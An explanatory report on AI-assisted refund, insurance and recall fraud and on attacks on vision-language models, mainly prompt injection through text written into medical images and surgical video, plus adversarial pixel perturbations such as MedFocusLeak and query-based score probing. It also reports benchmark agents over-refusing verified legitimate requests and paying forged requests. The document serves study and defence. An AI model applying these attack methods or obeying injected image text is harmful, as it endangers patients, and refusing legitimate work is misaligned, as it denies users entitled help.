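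A customer of the bag maker Bogg complained of twisted straps, then sent the same photo again with a rip added. In another case, a customer claimed that sneakers costing more than $600 had arrived stained and scuffed. When the shipping insurer asked for a video, the customer claimed to have thrown the shoes away because there was glass in the box.

These fraudsters were careless, which is probably why we know about them. A customer who removed the watermark and edited a new photo would be more likely to succeed and go unreported.

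Spotting a fake does not always prevent the refund. Xiao describes a clothing seller who agreed to refund a customer if the customer cut up the garment. In the customer's photo, the cuts were neatly serrated and a bow was missing. When the seller pointed out these flaws, the customer immediately withdrew the request, but applied again the next day and asked the platform to decide. The seller refused the claim, but the platform paid it anyway.

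In a larger fraud in Hengshan county, Hunan province, a man surnamed Tan placed more than 100 orders for expensive fruit in four months, used AI to make the fruit look rotten, claimed refunds without returning it, and then sold it. Police found 75 phones at his home, according to CCTV News's *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (2026). He had obtained 60 durians and five boxes of cherries worth over 16,000 yuan (about $2,200), and the court sentenced him to a year in prison, partly because he already had a fraud conviction. The goods averaged nearly 250 yuan apiece, far above the 20 yuan that the Taobao worker mentioned, so platforms pay out on more than trivial claims.

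Customers in China who fake photos to get refunds often claim too little to face criminal fraud charges. A lawyer in Asia Business Daily's *AI Becomes a New Weapon for Black Consumers* ("black consumers" is a Korean term for customers who make abusive claims) puts the criminal threshold at 3,000 yuan, while many of the disputed products cost under 100 yuan.

### Is the fraud growing?

Fake damage claims made with AI are probably increasing, but the strongest claims about this come from companies that sell protection against them. The head of Yofi, a fraud-prevention company, told Modern Retail that fake return claims made with AI had gone from occasional to daily across its merchants. Forter, which also sells fraud prevention, calls AI-generated damage claims the fastest-growing form of return abuse, according to Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and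 refund scams*. The fastest-growing form of abuse can still be rare. Bogg, which doesn't sell fraud prevention, sees a couple of cases a month.

Experts also told Modern Retail that fake images are still not the most common technique. Some fraudsters instead alter return labels so that an empty box appears to reach the retailer's warehouse. The refund rule can also matter more than the quality of the evidence. Lu's *China teen makes fraudulent returns on cosmetics platform, profiting US$570,000 from resale* describes a 17-year-old in Shanghai who exploited a loophole in a platform's refund policy to make 11,900 false applications. He gained four million yuan, about 250 times the value of Tan's fruit.

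### How well do AI agents judge forged evidence?

*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng et al., 2026) measured how often models accept forgeries, which court cases and interviews cannot establish. It tested personal agents, which answer messages on their owners' behalf and can spend their money. The researchers drew on real frauds to write 152 scenarios in areas such as shopping, travel and medical services, each with four difficulty levels, for a total of 608 tasks.

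Another AI model acted as the fraudster in a simulated environment with 50 applications. It could send forged images, documents, websites, apps and videos, and it changed its approach when the agent refused. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's actions lost money or leaked sensitive information, so an agreement to pay was not enough.

In one scenario, a fraudster posed as the owner's wife and proposed a family holiday. The fraudster controlled a screenshot, a brochure, a website and a booking app, which all gave matching details. GPT-5.6-Sol treated the matching details as evidence that the offer was genuine and paid $2,400 through the fake app. A shop's agent could make the same mistake when one customer supplies a photo, a receipt and a chat record that agree with each other.

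The researchers also gave the agents 84 legitimate requests, to see whether the safer models were simply refusing too much.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Forged items not recognised | Legitimate requests wrongly refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.1% | 56.0% | 32.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 49.4% | 16.7% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 14.3% | 43.1% | 51.2% | 22.6% |
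| Kimi K3 | 20.7% | 52.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 24.2% | 21.7% | 25.0% | 59.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 29.9% | 40.2% | 17.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.5% | 61.7% | 14.3% | 25.0% |

Recognising a forgery and acting safely are different abilities. Qwen 3.8 Flash identified the most forgeries but still fell for almost a quarter of the attacks. Claude Opus 5 fell for the fewest attacks despite failing to identify more than half of the forgeries, but it also refused 32.1% of the legitimate requests even though verification had confirmed them. GPT-5.6-Sol seldom refused legitimate requests outright, but it completed only a quarter of them and fell for more than a third of the attacks.

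The researchers ran 86 of the harder scenarios on all seven models, with and without the forged material, to measure its effect. Average attack success was 19.9% without the material and 29.2% with it, even though the agents carried out more of the relevant verification steps when it was present (65.1%, compared with 54.7%). These scenarios deliberately restricted independent confirmation, so an agent could check diligently and never reach anybody who knew the truth. Convincing pictures may not account for the whole increase in attack success, because the forged material also included websites and apps through which the agent could pay.

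He and colleagues also tested two models with five safety rules added to their instructions. Under one rule, the agent had to verify the requester's identity through an independent channel before paying. Under another, it had to distrust contact details the requester supplied. On the Chinese tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol's attack success rate fell from 34.8% to 10.8%, and its average loss fell from 1,754 yuan to 139 yuan. Yet the share of forged items it failed to identify rose from 50.4% to 63.5%. The scoring may explain part of this rise, since an agent that refused to pay without calling the item fake got no credit for recognising it. The rules helped MiniMax-M3 less. Its attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 13.0% on the Chinese tasks but rose slightly on the English ones.

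Applying these results to support desks is an inference. A personal agent protects its owner from a stranger, while a support agent decides whether its employer owes a customer money, and can often check order records that the customer cannot alter. The attack rates also varied by subject, and in the shopping tasks they were only 13.1% in Chinese and 5.7% in English. Still, the result for GPT-5.6-Sol is mildly encouraging for shops, because a rule about what counts as confirmation can prevent losses even when the model does not recognise the forgery.

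### What tighter checks cost honest customers

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 damage claims, of which 20 are fake. Its detector catches 80% of the fake claims and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. If the shop automatically refuses every flagged claim, it will refuse 16 fake claims and 49 genuine ones, so about three-quarters of the refusals will be mistakes.

Asking for more evidence is gentler than refusing a claim, but it still takes the customer's time. Bogg doesn't always ask for genuinely defective bags back, because they are large and expensive to ship. But it now requires customers to return any bag with a suspicious defect. Its customer experience manager, Maggie Kwasnica, regrets that honest customers must "jump through all these additional hoops".

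After Tan made false claims using fake photographs, several platforms marked the whole of Hengshan county as high-risk. Sellers stopped shipping durians and cherries to any address there, so his neighbours could no longer buy the fruit online.

Wu Shenkuo, a law professor who spoke to Xiao, proposes that software do the first review of ordinary small claims, while people examine large orders, new accounts and frequent refunds. This seems sensible, though it puts an extra burden on honest newcomers. Platform workers told Zhang's team that reviewers may already give a customer's history too much weight compared with the evidence in the case.

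### Insurance and product recalls

An insurance claimant can edit a photograph to exaggerate real damage, for example by turning a small dent in a car into a crushed door. This is harder to judge than an invented accident because the car, the date and some of the damage are genuine. The law firm Debevoise's analysis, *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), suggests asking for photographs from several angles that include an object of known size, or guiding the claimant through a live video inspection. It also warns insurers against delaying or wrongly denying legitimate claims. An insurer that finds an exaggeration must still decide whether to pay for the real dent. Many insurers pay the undisputed part when the proof of fraud is uncertain, although most property policies let them reject the whole claim for an intentional lie.

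In a product recall, a fraudster may never have owned the product. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for information about recall fraud in April 2026 and received twenty comments, which Foley & Lardner's *When Recalls Go Rogue* summarises. Sedgwick, a company that manages recalls, reported 20,000 suspected fraudulent claims in one example, though this figure does not show how many used AI images. Companies would once have paid such claims and counted them as completed recalls, making a recall look more successful than it was.

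Truepic, which sells photo-verification software, recommends requiring a live photo instead of an upload. This stops people from simply uploading a fabricated file, but they can still point the camera at another picture, and Zhang's team notes that fraudsters can feed false video into a phone's camera system. Several other commenters prefer to have the product, or a critical part of it, sent back. That is the strongest proof, but the extra effort will probably discourage some owners from taking part, and they may keep using a product recalled as dangerous.

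## Can text placed in a medical image change the diagnosis?

A few words placed in a medical image are often enough to make a VLM misread it. In laboratory tests, such text has made VLMs overlook cancers they would otherwise have reported, and report tumours in healthy brains. Unlike a customer who fakes a photo of damage to get a refund, a patient rarely gains from a wrong diagnosis, so the attacker is usually someone else, who first needs access to the image.

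The two errors cause different harm. A missed cancer delays treatment, while a false alarm causes considerable fear and leads to more scans and perhaps a biopsy. Doctors measure the two errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears. A model that labelled every image "tumour" would have perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero.

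### Cancers that the models stopped reporting

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues ran what they believed was the first test of prompt injection in medicine, reported in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025). The 2024 models they tested are long out of date, but later researchers have built on the design.

The team used images from 18 patients, each showing a clearly visible cancer confirmed by tissue analysis. Nine were CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver. The others were photographs of melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer), endoscopic views of the gut, and microscope images of stained tissue. The team gave each model an image and asked it to describe what it showed by filling in a template.

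In the attacked versions, the researchers added an instruction to name the organ but report that it looked healthy. They typed it into the prompt, wrote it on a blank area beside the scan, or put it in a separate image that the model received first. Some of the lettering was large and clear, and some was tiny or almost the same colour as the background. A physician scored the answers to all 594 attacks.

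| Model | Cancers missed in unaltered images | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The researchers measured the attack's success as the increase in the percentage of cancers missed. GPT-4o missed 22% of cancers normally and 89% under attack, so the attack success rate was 67 percentage points. The instruction cut the number of cancers GPT-4o reported from 78 in 100 to 11, suppressing about six in seven of its correct findings. Reka Core missed slightly more cancers than GPT-4o under attack, but it missed so many without the attack that the attack's success rate was only 51 points.

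Hiding the text made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers when the text was clear but only 14% when it was faint. That is below its ordinary miss rate, so it probably couldn't read the faint text at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate fell from 58% to 33%. An instruction in an earlier image did less harm than one beside the scan.

The 594 attacks reused the same 18 patients, only three for each type of image, so the study is better evidence that the attack works than of how often it would work in a hospital. Every patient had cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms. The researchers also had to leave out Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards stopped it from interpreting radiology images, which protected it from the attack but also made it unusable for the task.

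Clusmann's team then tried two defences. One was a sentence reminding the model to follow the highest ethical standards as a medical AI system. The other was a second copy of the model acting as supervisor, which checked the image for malicious content and could replace the first copy's answer. Neither defence worked for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Reka Core, alone or combined.

The one-sentence ethical reminder cut the share of successful attacks only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 64.8% (35 of 54 scenarios) to 27.8% (15 of 54). Some of those 15 were probably ordinary mistakes, since the model missed 17% of cancers even in unaltered images. But nobody rewrote the attack to get round the reminder, as a real attacker would. The defence is also hard to recommend to a hospital that may change supplier, because it worked on only one model in four.

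### Tumours reported in healthy brains

Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, tested the opposite error on a much larger scale. They asked ten models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour, and analysed 27,000 answers. None of the models had been validated for clinical diagnosis, and they made many errors on unaltered images, with a median sensitivity of 0.79 and a median specificity of 0.59.

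When the researchers put a visible false radiology report in the image, all ten models called every healthy brain diseased, so specificity fell to zero. Text that human reviewers could not see was less effective, but it still raised the median false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients whom a model wrongly flags) to 0.84 and lowered median accuracy from 0.69 to 0.43.

As a defence, Akbasli's team used immune prompting, their term for a set of protective instructions that the model works through in several stages. Against the hidden text, it lowered the median false-positive rate from 0.84 to 0.67 and raised accuracy to 0.56, but three of the models still flagged every healthy patient.

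Suppose a hospital used such a model to screen 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a tumour. At the median rates, the 950 without one would receive the following numbers of false alarms.

| Condition | False-positive rate | False alarms among 950 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.41 | about 390 |
| Hidden text, with protective prompting | 0.67 | about 637 |
| Hidden text | 0.84 | about 798 |
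| Visible false report | 1.00 | 950 |

Even without an attack (first row), the model is too inaccurate for hospitals to use for screening. At a sensitivity of 0.79, it would find about 40 of the 50 tumours, and fewer than one in ten of its warnings would be correct. Hidden text roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

A department would also probably notice an attack on this scale, because five in six of its patients would suddenly be diagnosed with brain tumours. A single cancer that the model fails to mention would attract much less attention, so the oncology result seems more concerning, even though the brain study is far larger.

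### Text on a surgeon's screen

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon works from video taken by a camera inside the patient's body. A VLM given the same video could warn of bleeding or a sponge left behind. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 short clips from public collections of surgical and colonoscopy videos. The eight tasks included spotting sponges, needles, polyps and bleeding, recognising the stage of an operation, and rating the surgeon's skill.

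The researchers placed a small box in the top right corner of the video. It looked like the status display of a detection program and showed a false result. The box appeared in only the first frame, only the last frame, the first half of the clip, or the whole clip. In a separate test, they typed a false statement into the prompt instead. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

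| Model | No attack | First frame | Last frame | First half | Whole clip | Typed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

False text lowered accuracy more the longer it stayed on screen. A 30-second clip at 25 frames per second has 750 frames, and false text in only the first one cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy by almost half. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, and its responses occasionally included a warning that the overlay did not match the video. Its accuracy still fell from 0.80 to 0.50 when the text stayed on screen throughout.

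The researchers examined bleeding more closely using ten clips with visible bleeding and ten without, and kept a false status message on screen throughout each clip. The first pair of columns below shows missed bleeding, and the second pair shows false alarms.

| Model | Bleeding missed, no attack | Bleeding missed, attack | False alarms, no attack | False alarms, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 23% | 10% | 33% |
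| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 43% | 27% | 80% |
| o4-mini-high | 20% | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0% | 58% | 30% | 97% |

The same method can therefore make the system miss bleeding or raise false alarms. Missed bleeding is the more dangerous error, because a surgical team that relies on the warning system may respond late. Frequent false alarms are also dangerous, because people learn to ignore the system.

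A surgeon might notice a boxed message that there is no bleeding, so Zhang's team also disguised the message as a readout from the operating equipment, or wrote it in small red letters. With the disguised readout, o4-mini-high missed the bleeding in half of the clips that showed it, the same rate as with the obvious box. The two Gemini models missed it in only 7% and 10% of attempts. With only ten clips, small differences between these figures mean little.

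### Did the text change what the models saw?

A model might identify the blood correctly but still base its verdict on the text in the image. To test this, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues asked the models to judge the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict. If the text affected only the verdict, the four earlier judgements should have stayed correct.

Gemini 1.5 Pro judged all four properties correctly every time without the attack, but only 70% to 87% of the time with it. o4-mini-high's accuracy on flow fell from 73% to 37%. The attack affected judgements of colour least and those of flow and quantity most. The researchers conclude that the text corrupts the model's perception at an early stage.

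The written steps are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model that has already accepted the message may describe the flow in a way that fits it. Either way, the result weakens one of the defences the researchers propose, raising an alert when a model's intermediate observations contradict its verdict. If the text changes the observations too, they will often agree with the verdict, though colour might still reveal some attacks.

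Asking the models to reason step by step was not a reliable defence on its own. When they were under attack, it raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

The team tested only short clips with clear answers, while real operations last for hours. They ran the experiments in February 2026, but on models from 2024 and 2025. The overlay also resembled the output of a legitimate detection program, which a surgical model might reasonably rely on. This makes it another case of the trust boundary confusion that Chang and colleagues described in driving agents.

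### Have newer models solved the problem?

*AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) tested three models released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and they did no better. In April, the researchers gave the models magnified photographs of 26 harmless moles and 26 invasive melanomas, all with diagnoses confirmed from tissue. The researchers then added a single word to a corner of each picture, labeling the moles malignant and the melanomas benign.

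Accuracy was between 58% and 62% on the unaltered pictures, only a little better than guessing, and fell to between 0% and 1.9% with the false word in the corner. The word was a label rather than an instruction, and a model trained not to follow commands in images may still treat a label as information. This could explain why Claude did so badly here after resisting the hidden messages in Ding and colleagues' tests.

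The wrong diagnoses came without the usual warning signs. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same or rose, and their other answers, such as the location of the lesion, hardly changed. When the researchers asked again, the models repeated the same wrong diagnosis in 98% to 100% of cases, whereas they changed their diagnosis on 15% to 25% of the unaltered images. Anyone who checks a chatbot by asking it three times would therefore have found the manipulated answers more reassuring.

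This was a worst-case test, because the researchers knew each diagnosis and always wrote its opposite. An attacker who wanted only to hide cancers could write "benign" on every picture without knowing the diagnoses. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas even without added text, so this attack could have hidden at most four more.

Putting the word in the file's metadata worked as well as putting it in the picture, which is puzzling because Anthropic and OpenAI state that their models do not receive image metadata. The researchers used the companies' consumer websites, where other software may handle the file before the model does, and they did not establish how the word reached the model. Until someone does, the result for visible text is safer to rely on. The study tested no defences, and all three companies have since released newer models.

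### Labels that nobody meant as an attack

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to record how many lymph nodes contain cancer. For *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues asked five German pathology institutions to check at least 100 randomly chosen cases each. On average, 30.1% of cases included a marked slide, and two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

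The team then added true or false handwritten labels to slides and asked three models from 2024 about the stage of a tumour, the number of affected lymph nodes, or a genetic mutation. Without labels, average accuracy ranged from 31% on lymph nodes to 64% on mutations. All three models scored 0% when the labels were false. When the labels were true, GPT-4o scored 84% and the other two scored 100%.

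Even a logo could change the models' answers. The researchers added the watermark of an invented ovarian or prostate cancer centre to slides and asked where the tumour came from. The models were right 90% to 100% of the time when the logo matched the tissue, and 0% to 9% when it did not. Telling them to look only at the tissue and disregard labels made almost no difference.

Most real pen marks are presumably correct, because a pathologist wrote them after examining the slide, so a model that relies on them will usually give the right answer. A hospital that tests a model on marked slides may therefore conclude that the model can recognise cancer when it is only reading the pathologist's notes. The model may then misdiagnose a slide that has no note or carries one from another case.

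### Why a second check can miss the error

The supervisor in the oncology study probably failed because it received the same picture and instruction. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different kind of program would be a better check, using a system that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous. One part finds the five most similar photographs in a reference collection and takes the majority diagnosis. A VLM, which is also given those matches, then produces its own answer. If the two disagree, the system can flag the case for help.

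One experiment used two small open vision-language models and 344 photographs with faint false diagnoses written over the lesions. It also varied whether the search tool shrank the whole photograph before looking for matches or cropped it to the lesion first.

Cropping sounds sensible, but it kept the false text large enough for the search tool to read. In 55% of cases both parts then gave the same wrong answer, and in about 22% only one was wrong. The share of faulty cases that a disagreement check can catch is:

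one part wrong ÷ (one part wrong + both parts wrong) = 22 ÷ (22 + 55) ≈ 29%

When the tool shrank the whole photograph instead, the text became too small for it to read reliably. Both parts were wrong in 35% of cases and only one was wrong in about 46%, so the check could catch 57% of the faulty cases. That was a larger share than before, though the total number of faulty cases hardly changed.

A yes-or-no question makes this worse because two parts that are both wrong always agree. If the true answer is "cancer", both must have answered "not cancer". Unrelated text of the same size did not push the search towards a diagnosis, which suggests that the meaning of the words mattered, not just the clutter. Shrinking pictures is a weak defence because an attacker can write in larger letters.

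### How could the text get into a hospital's images?

All of these researchers altered the images themselves. An attacker would need to gain access to the images, and the possible routes differ greatly in difficulty and reach. Clusmann and colleagues point to outside imaging providers, discs and browser extensions, while Zhang's team considers the connection between the surgical camera and the model the most likely target in an operating theatre.

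| Route | What the attacker needs | What he could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Outside imaging provider | An accomplice there, or access to its computers | Scans of the patients it sends to the hospital |
| CD or DVD of scans | The disc itself, before the hospital copies it | Usually one patient |
| Hospital image archive | Entry to the network and the ability to add or replace files | Potentially many patients |
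| Link between camera and model | Control of the connection during the operation | The operation in progress |
| Browser extension | A member of staff who installs it and uses a chatbot in that browser | Whatever that person asks the chatbot |

Using the disc takes the least technical skill, but somebody has to handle it, while the browser extension can work from a distance. SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data* reports that the security company LayerX inserted instructions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chatbots using extensions that had no special permissions. That attack adds typed text without changing the scan, but in the surgical tests typed text did at least as much damage as most of the overlays.

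Hospital archives are often poorly protected. They exchange images using DICOM, a standard from 1993 in which most security features are optional. In *DICOMHawk*, Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 investigation that found nearly 4,000 DICOM devices open to the internet without security controls. These devices held more than 43.5 million patient records. An intruder who can read those records cannot necessarily change them, however, and one who can change them could also lock the hospital out and demand a ransom, which would probably earn most criminals more than causing a false diagnosis.

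To see what intruders do, Elzer's team ran decoy imaging servers for 424 days, until August 2026. The decoys accepted uploaded images, so an intruder could have tried to plant an altered scan. The servers received 9,889 connections but only 93 commands. Of these, 66 checked whether the server was responding, 26 searched for records, and one requested a particular study. Nobody uploaded an image. More than half of the searches came from a single university address and were probably research.

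The decoys' web page also received 76,614 failed logins, of which only 40 used names or passwords that suggested a medical target. This fits the surgical team's acknowledgment that there is little evidence of how common prompt injection attacks are. The login data don't rule out targeted attacks, because the decoys ran on a university network and rented cloud servers, while someone targeting a particular patient would go to that patient's hospital.

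## Can altered pixels or fabricated scans deceive medical image models?

Laboratory tests suggest that altered pixels and fabricated scans can both deceive medical image models, though neither seems as dependable as a false label written on the picture. An attacker who fears that a radiologist will notice words on a scan can instead change its pixels slightly, so that the scan looks unaltered but the model misreads it. A fabricated scan shows a tumour or fracture that the patient does not have, so it may deceive even a model that reads the picture correctly.

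### Why scans are harder to alter unnoticed

In a greyscale scan, each pixel has equal red, green and blue values. Changing them separately leaves coloured specks that stand out on an X-ray, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to change all three together. In a scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that leaves one million values to adjust instead of three million, which gives the attacker less total influence on the model. The area that matters for the diagnosis may also be small, and radiologists examine it most closely.

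Other features of medical images help the attacker. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that hospitals take images in standard positions and at standard exposures, so a perturbation does not have to survive the changes in angle and light that a sticker on a road sign must. Specialists also disagree about difficult images, so if an attacker alters only borderline cases, the wrong answer looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

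Researchers attacked three programs that judged whether a retina showed diabetic eye disease, whether a chest X-ray showed a collapsed lung, and whether a mole was a melanoma. On unaltered images, the programs were right 91%, 95% and 88% of the time. With full access to each program, the researchers altered the images' pixels and reduced its accuracy to zero. When they developed the pixel changes on a separately trained program of the same design, accuracy fell to 0.01%, 15% and 38%. These were easy targets because each program had only two possible answers, so any error gave the attacker's answer. A vision-language model (VLM) is a harder target because it writes free text and the attacker often doesn't know which image encoder it uses.

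### An attack on the background

MedFocusLeak, an attack by Ghosh and colleagues, alters a scan only outside the diseased area. GPT-4 first writes a false but believable finding for the scan. Another program outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack selects ten large squares outside it. It then adjusts the pixels in those squares, by up to 16/255, until public encoders give them vectors similar to those of an image containing the false finding.

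This may achieve little if the model continues to concentrate on the tumour. When a VLM writes a word, it gives each part of the image a weight, known as attention, that controls how much that part contributes. The researchers therefore also minimised this quantity:

log(attention on the diagnostic region) − log(attention on the altered background)

If 80% of the attention is on the tumour and 20% on the background, the result is log(80/20), or about 1.4. If the attack reverses the shares, the result is about −1.4.

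The attacker needs the image file, several public models and at most a few trial queries, but no access to the target model's internals. Ghosh's team tested the attack on 1,000 public images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound images and skin photographs. GPT-4 then compared each model's findings before and after the attack and judged how far they had shifted toward a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Higher scores in the table mean a more successful attack.

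| Model | Type | Best earlier attack | MedFocusLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | Open, general | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open, general | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | Closed, general | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed, general | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 0.35 | 0.40 |

In one example, a model reported a possible brain tumour on an MRI scan, then described the altered scan as normal. In a separate comparison, removing the attention step lowered the score against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.46 to 0.27.

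The researchers describe their measure both as a score and as a success rate, so a score of 0.48 may not mean 48 wrong diagnoses in 100. Two sets of ultrasound results, including GPT-5's, are labeled "predicted" and may be estimates. The gains over earlier attacks are modest.

The claim that the changes are imperceptible is weaker still. Three medical interns rated the quality of a sample of the altered images at an average of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 meant that the changes were noticeable but the scan was still readable, and 5 meant that it looked identical to the original. They gave images from an earlier attack, FOA-Attack, only 1.5, so MedFocusLeak hides its changes better. An attacker could make the changes fainter, but at a limit of 4/255 the attack's score against Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.48 to 0.33.

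These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that background changes transferred poorly between models. MedFocusLeak's attention step may explain the difference, though the two teams also used different images and measures of success. Tissue can fill most of a pathology slide image, which leaves less background for an attack to alter.

### An attack that uses the model's scores

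*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes an attack in which the attacker submits images to the target model and reads its next-token scores. These are the numbers the model gives each possible next word before choosing one.

Suppose a model correctly answers B to a multiple-choice question about an X-ray. If an attacker sees only the letter, most small changes to the image appear to do nothing. But if he can see that B scored 6.0 and C scored 5.2, and that slightly brightening one corner narrows the gap from 0.8 to 0.7, he knows the change helped. He can keep going until C overtakes B. The researchers used broad, smooth changes instead of altering each pixel independently, which leaves far fewer combinations to try. Such changes can also pass for the effects of ordinary image processing.

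An attack that altered image pixels within a fixed limit overturned more than 40% of the answers that three models had originally got right on questions from MedXpertQA, a medical test set. Two of the models, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, are medical, and the third, Qwen3-VL-Instruct 4B, is general-purpose. The images included radiology scans, pathology slides and electrocardiograms. The attack worked better when it could change colours than when it could change only brightness, as one would expect, because a grey scan has fewer values to adjust.

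This figure excludes the models' ordinary errors. However, a small model may choose the right option on a hard question by only a narrow margin, which makes the answer easy to change. The models also had to pick from a list, while a radiology report is free text. A supplier can block this method by withholding the scores, although the attacker could still try a transfer attack.

An attacker who plants an altered scan usually can't know what a doctor will ask the model about it. In *SPARTA*, Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) designed perturbations that keep working when the question changes. Their attack succeeded 67% of the time on average across three medical models, compared with 62% for an earlier method. Rewording the question is therefore unlikely to offer much protection.

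### COVID-19 X-rays and a vulnerability score

Zhang and colleagues tested mainly everyday photographs but included a small medical test. They asked GPT-4.1 to sort 100 chest X-rays into four equally common categories: normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity (a general term for cloudy areas in the lungs). Their attack succeeded 61% of the time.

The researchers counted a misdiagnosis as a success but did not report how often GPT-4.1 misread the unaltered X-rays, so some of the 61 errors may have occurred without the attack. The categories also overlap because the model's instructions defined lung opacity broadly enough to include the cloudy areas typical of COVID-19. In the illustrated example, the attack changed the answer from lung opacity to COVID-19, two conditions that the researchers acknowledge are hard to tell apart. The test shows that a general attack can disrupt a medical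 reading, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

*VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) proposes a standard way to score the weaknesses of medical vision-language models. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude, rate a model's answers from 0 (no impact) to 4 (critical impact) on eight risks, for a maximum total of 32. The risks include prompt injection, leaks of confidential data, false information and harm to medical decisions. The researchers built more than 30,000 test cases from 5,000 chest X-rays, some with manipulated questions and others with altered images. The image alterations included random noise, checkerboards, stray arrows and hidden data.

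The score for visual attacks rose by 0.064 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores normally vary), while the score for prompt injection rose by 0.740. This fits the earlier explanation that random noise does little because its effects mostly cancel out. It is also consistent with the greater success of other attacks, because Sadanandan and Behzadan adjusted the strength of their alterations but did not use a model's gradients to calculate the change to each pixel.

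The ratings in VSF-Med are also hard to trust. VSF-Med reports in one place that the correlation between the two judges exceeded 0.82 for every risk, and in another that it ranged from 0.22 to 0.76. It gives an average disagreement of up to 6.32 points, which is impossible on a 0-to-4 scale. The paper is a helpful checklist of what to test, but its numbers add very little to the evidence on perturbations.

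### Why not simply swap the scan?

An attacker who can alter a file in a hospital's archive could probably replace it with another patient's scan. The swap takes no calculation, works on any model, and may mislead the doctor too.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, and that a perturbation leaves the identifying features intact. Software could therefore compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for a picture already submitted for another claim.

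This answer holds only where somebody makes such checks. A perturbation is also useful to an attacker if a person will examine the image later and must not notice anything odd, as when an insurer audits a claim. Otherwise, it is easier to swap the scan or add a false label. An intruder who wants to harm a particular patient could also edit the written report, which the treating doctor may read before looking at the scan.

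Hospitals could detect both swaps and perturbations by having the scanner store a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image when it takes the picture. Any later change to the file would give it a different hash. Finlayson's team suggest that an eye doctor could get around this by sticking a calculated patch on the camera lens, so that every picture contained the attack before it was hashed. In their tests, patches developed on a separate model reduced accuracy to below 10% for all three diagnoses. Patches cut from real medical images left it between 67.5% and 92.1%, so the calculated pattern caused most of the drop in accuracy. But the researchers added the patches to image files and did not try one on a real lens.

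### Who would gain from a wrong reading?

The usual list of motives comes largely from the same team, which set it out in a 2018 paper. That paper concentrates on fraud by people who already produce or handle the images and so don't need to break into a hospital. Samuel Finlayson and other researchers developed the argument in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), an article in *Science*.

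In one of the paper's scenarios, an insurer pays for skin surgery only if software confirms that a mole is dangerous, so a dishonest dermatologist alters photographs of borderline moles to get that answer. The dishonesty is realistic, since a Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, without using adversarial images. In another scenario, a drug company alters scans to make tumours appear to respond to treatment. The temptation could be large, since one study cited in the paper put the median revenue from a cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval.

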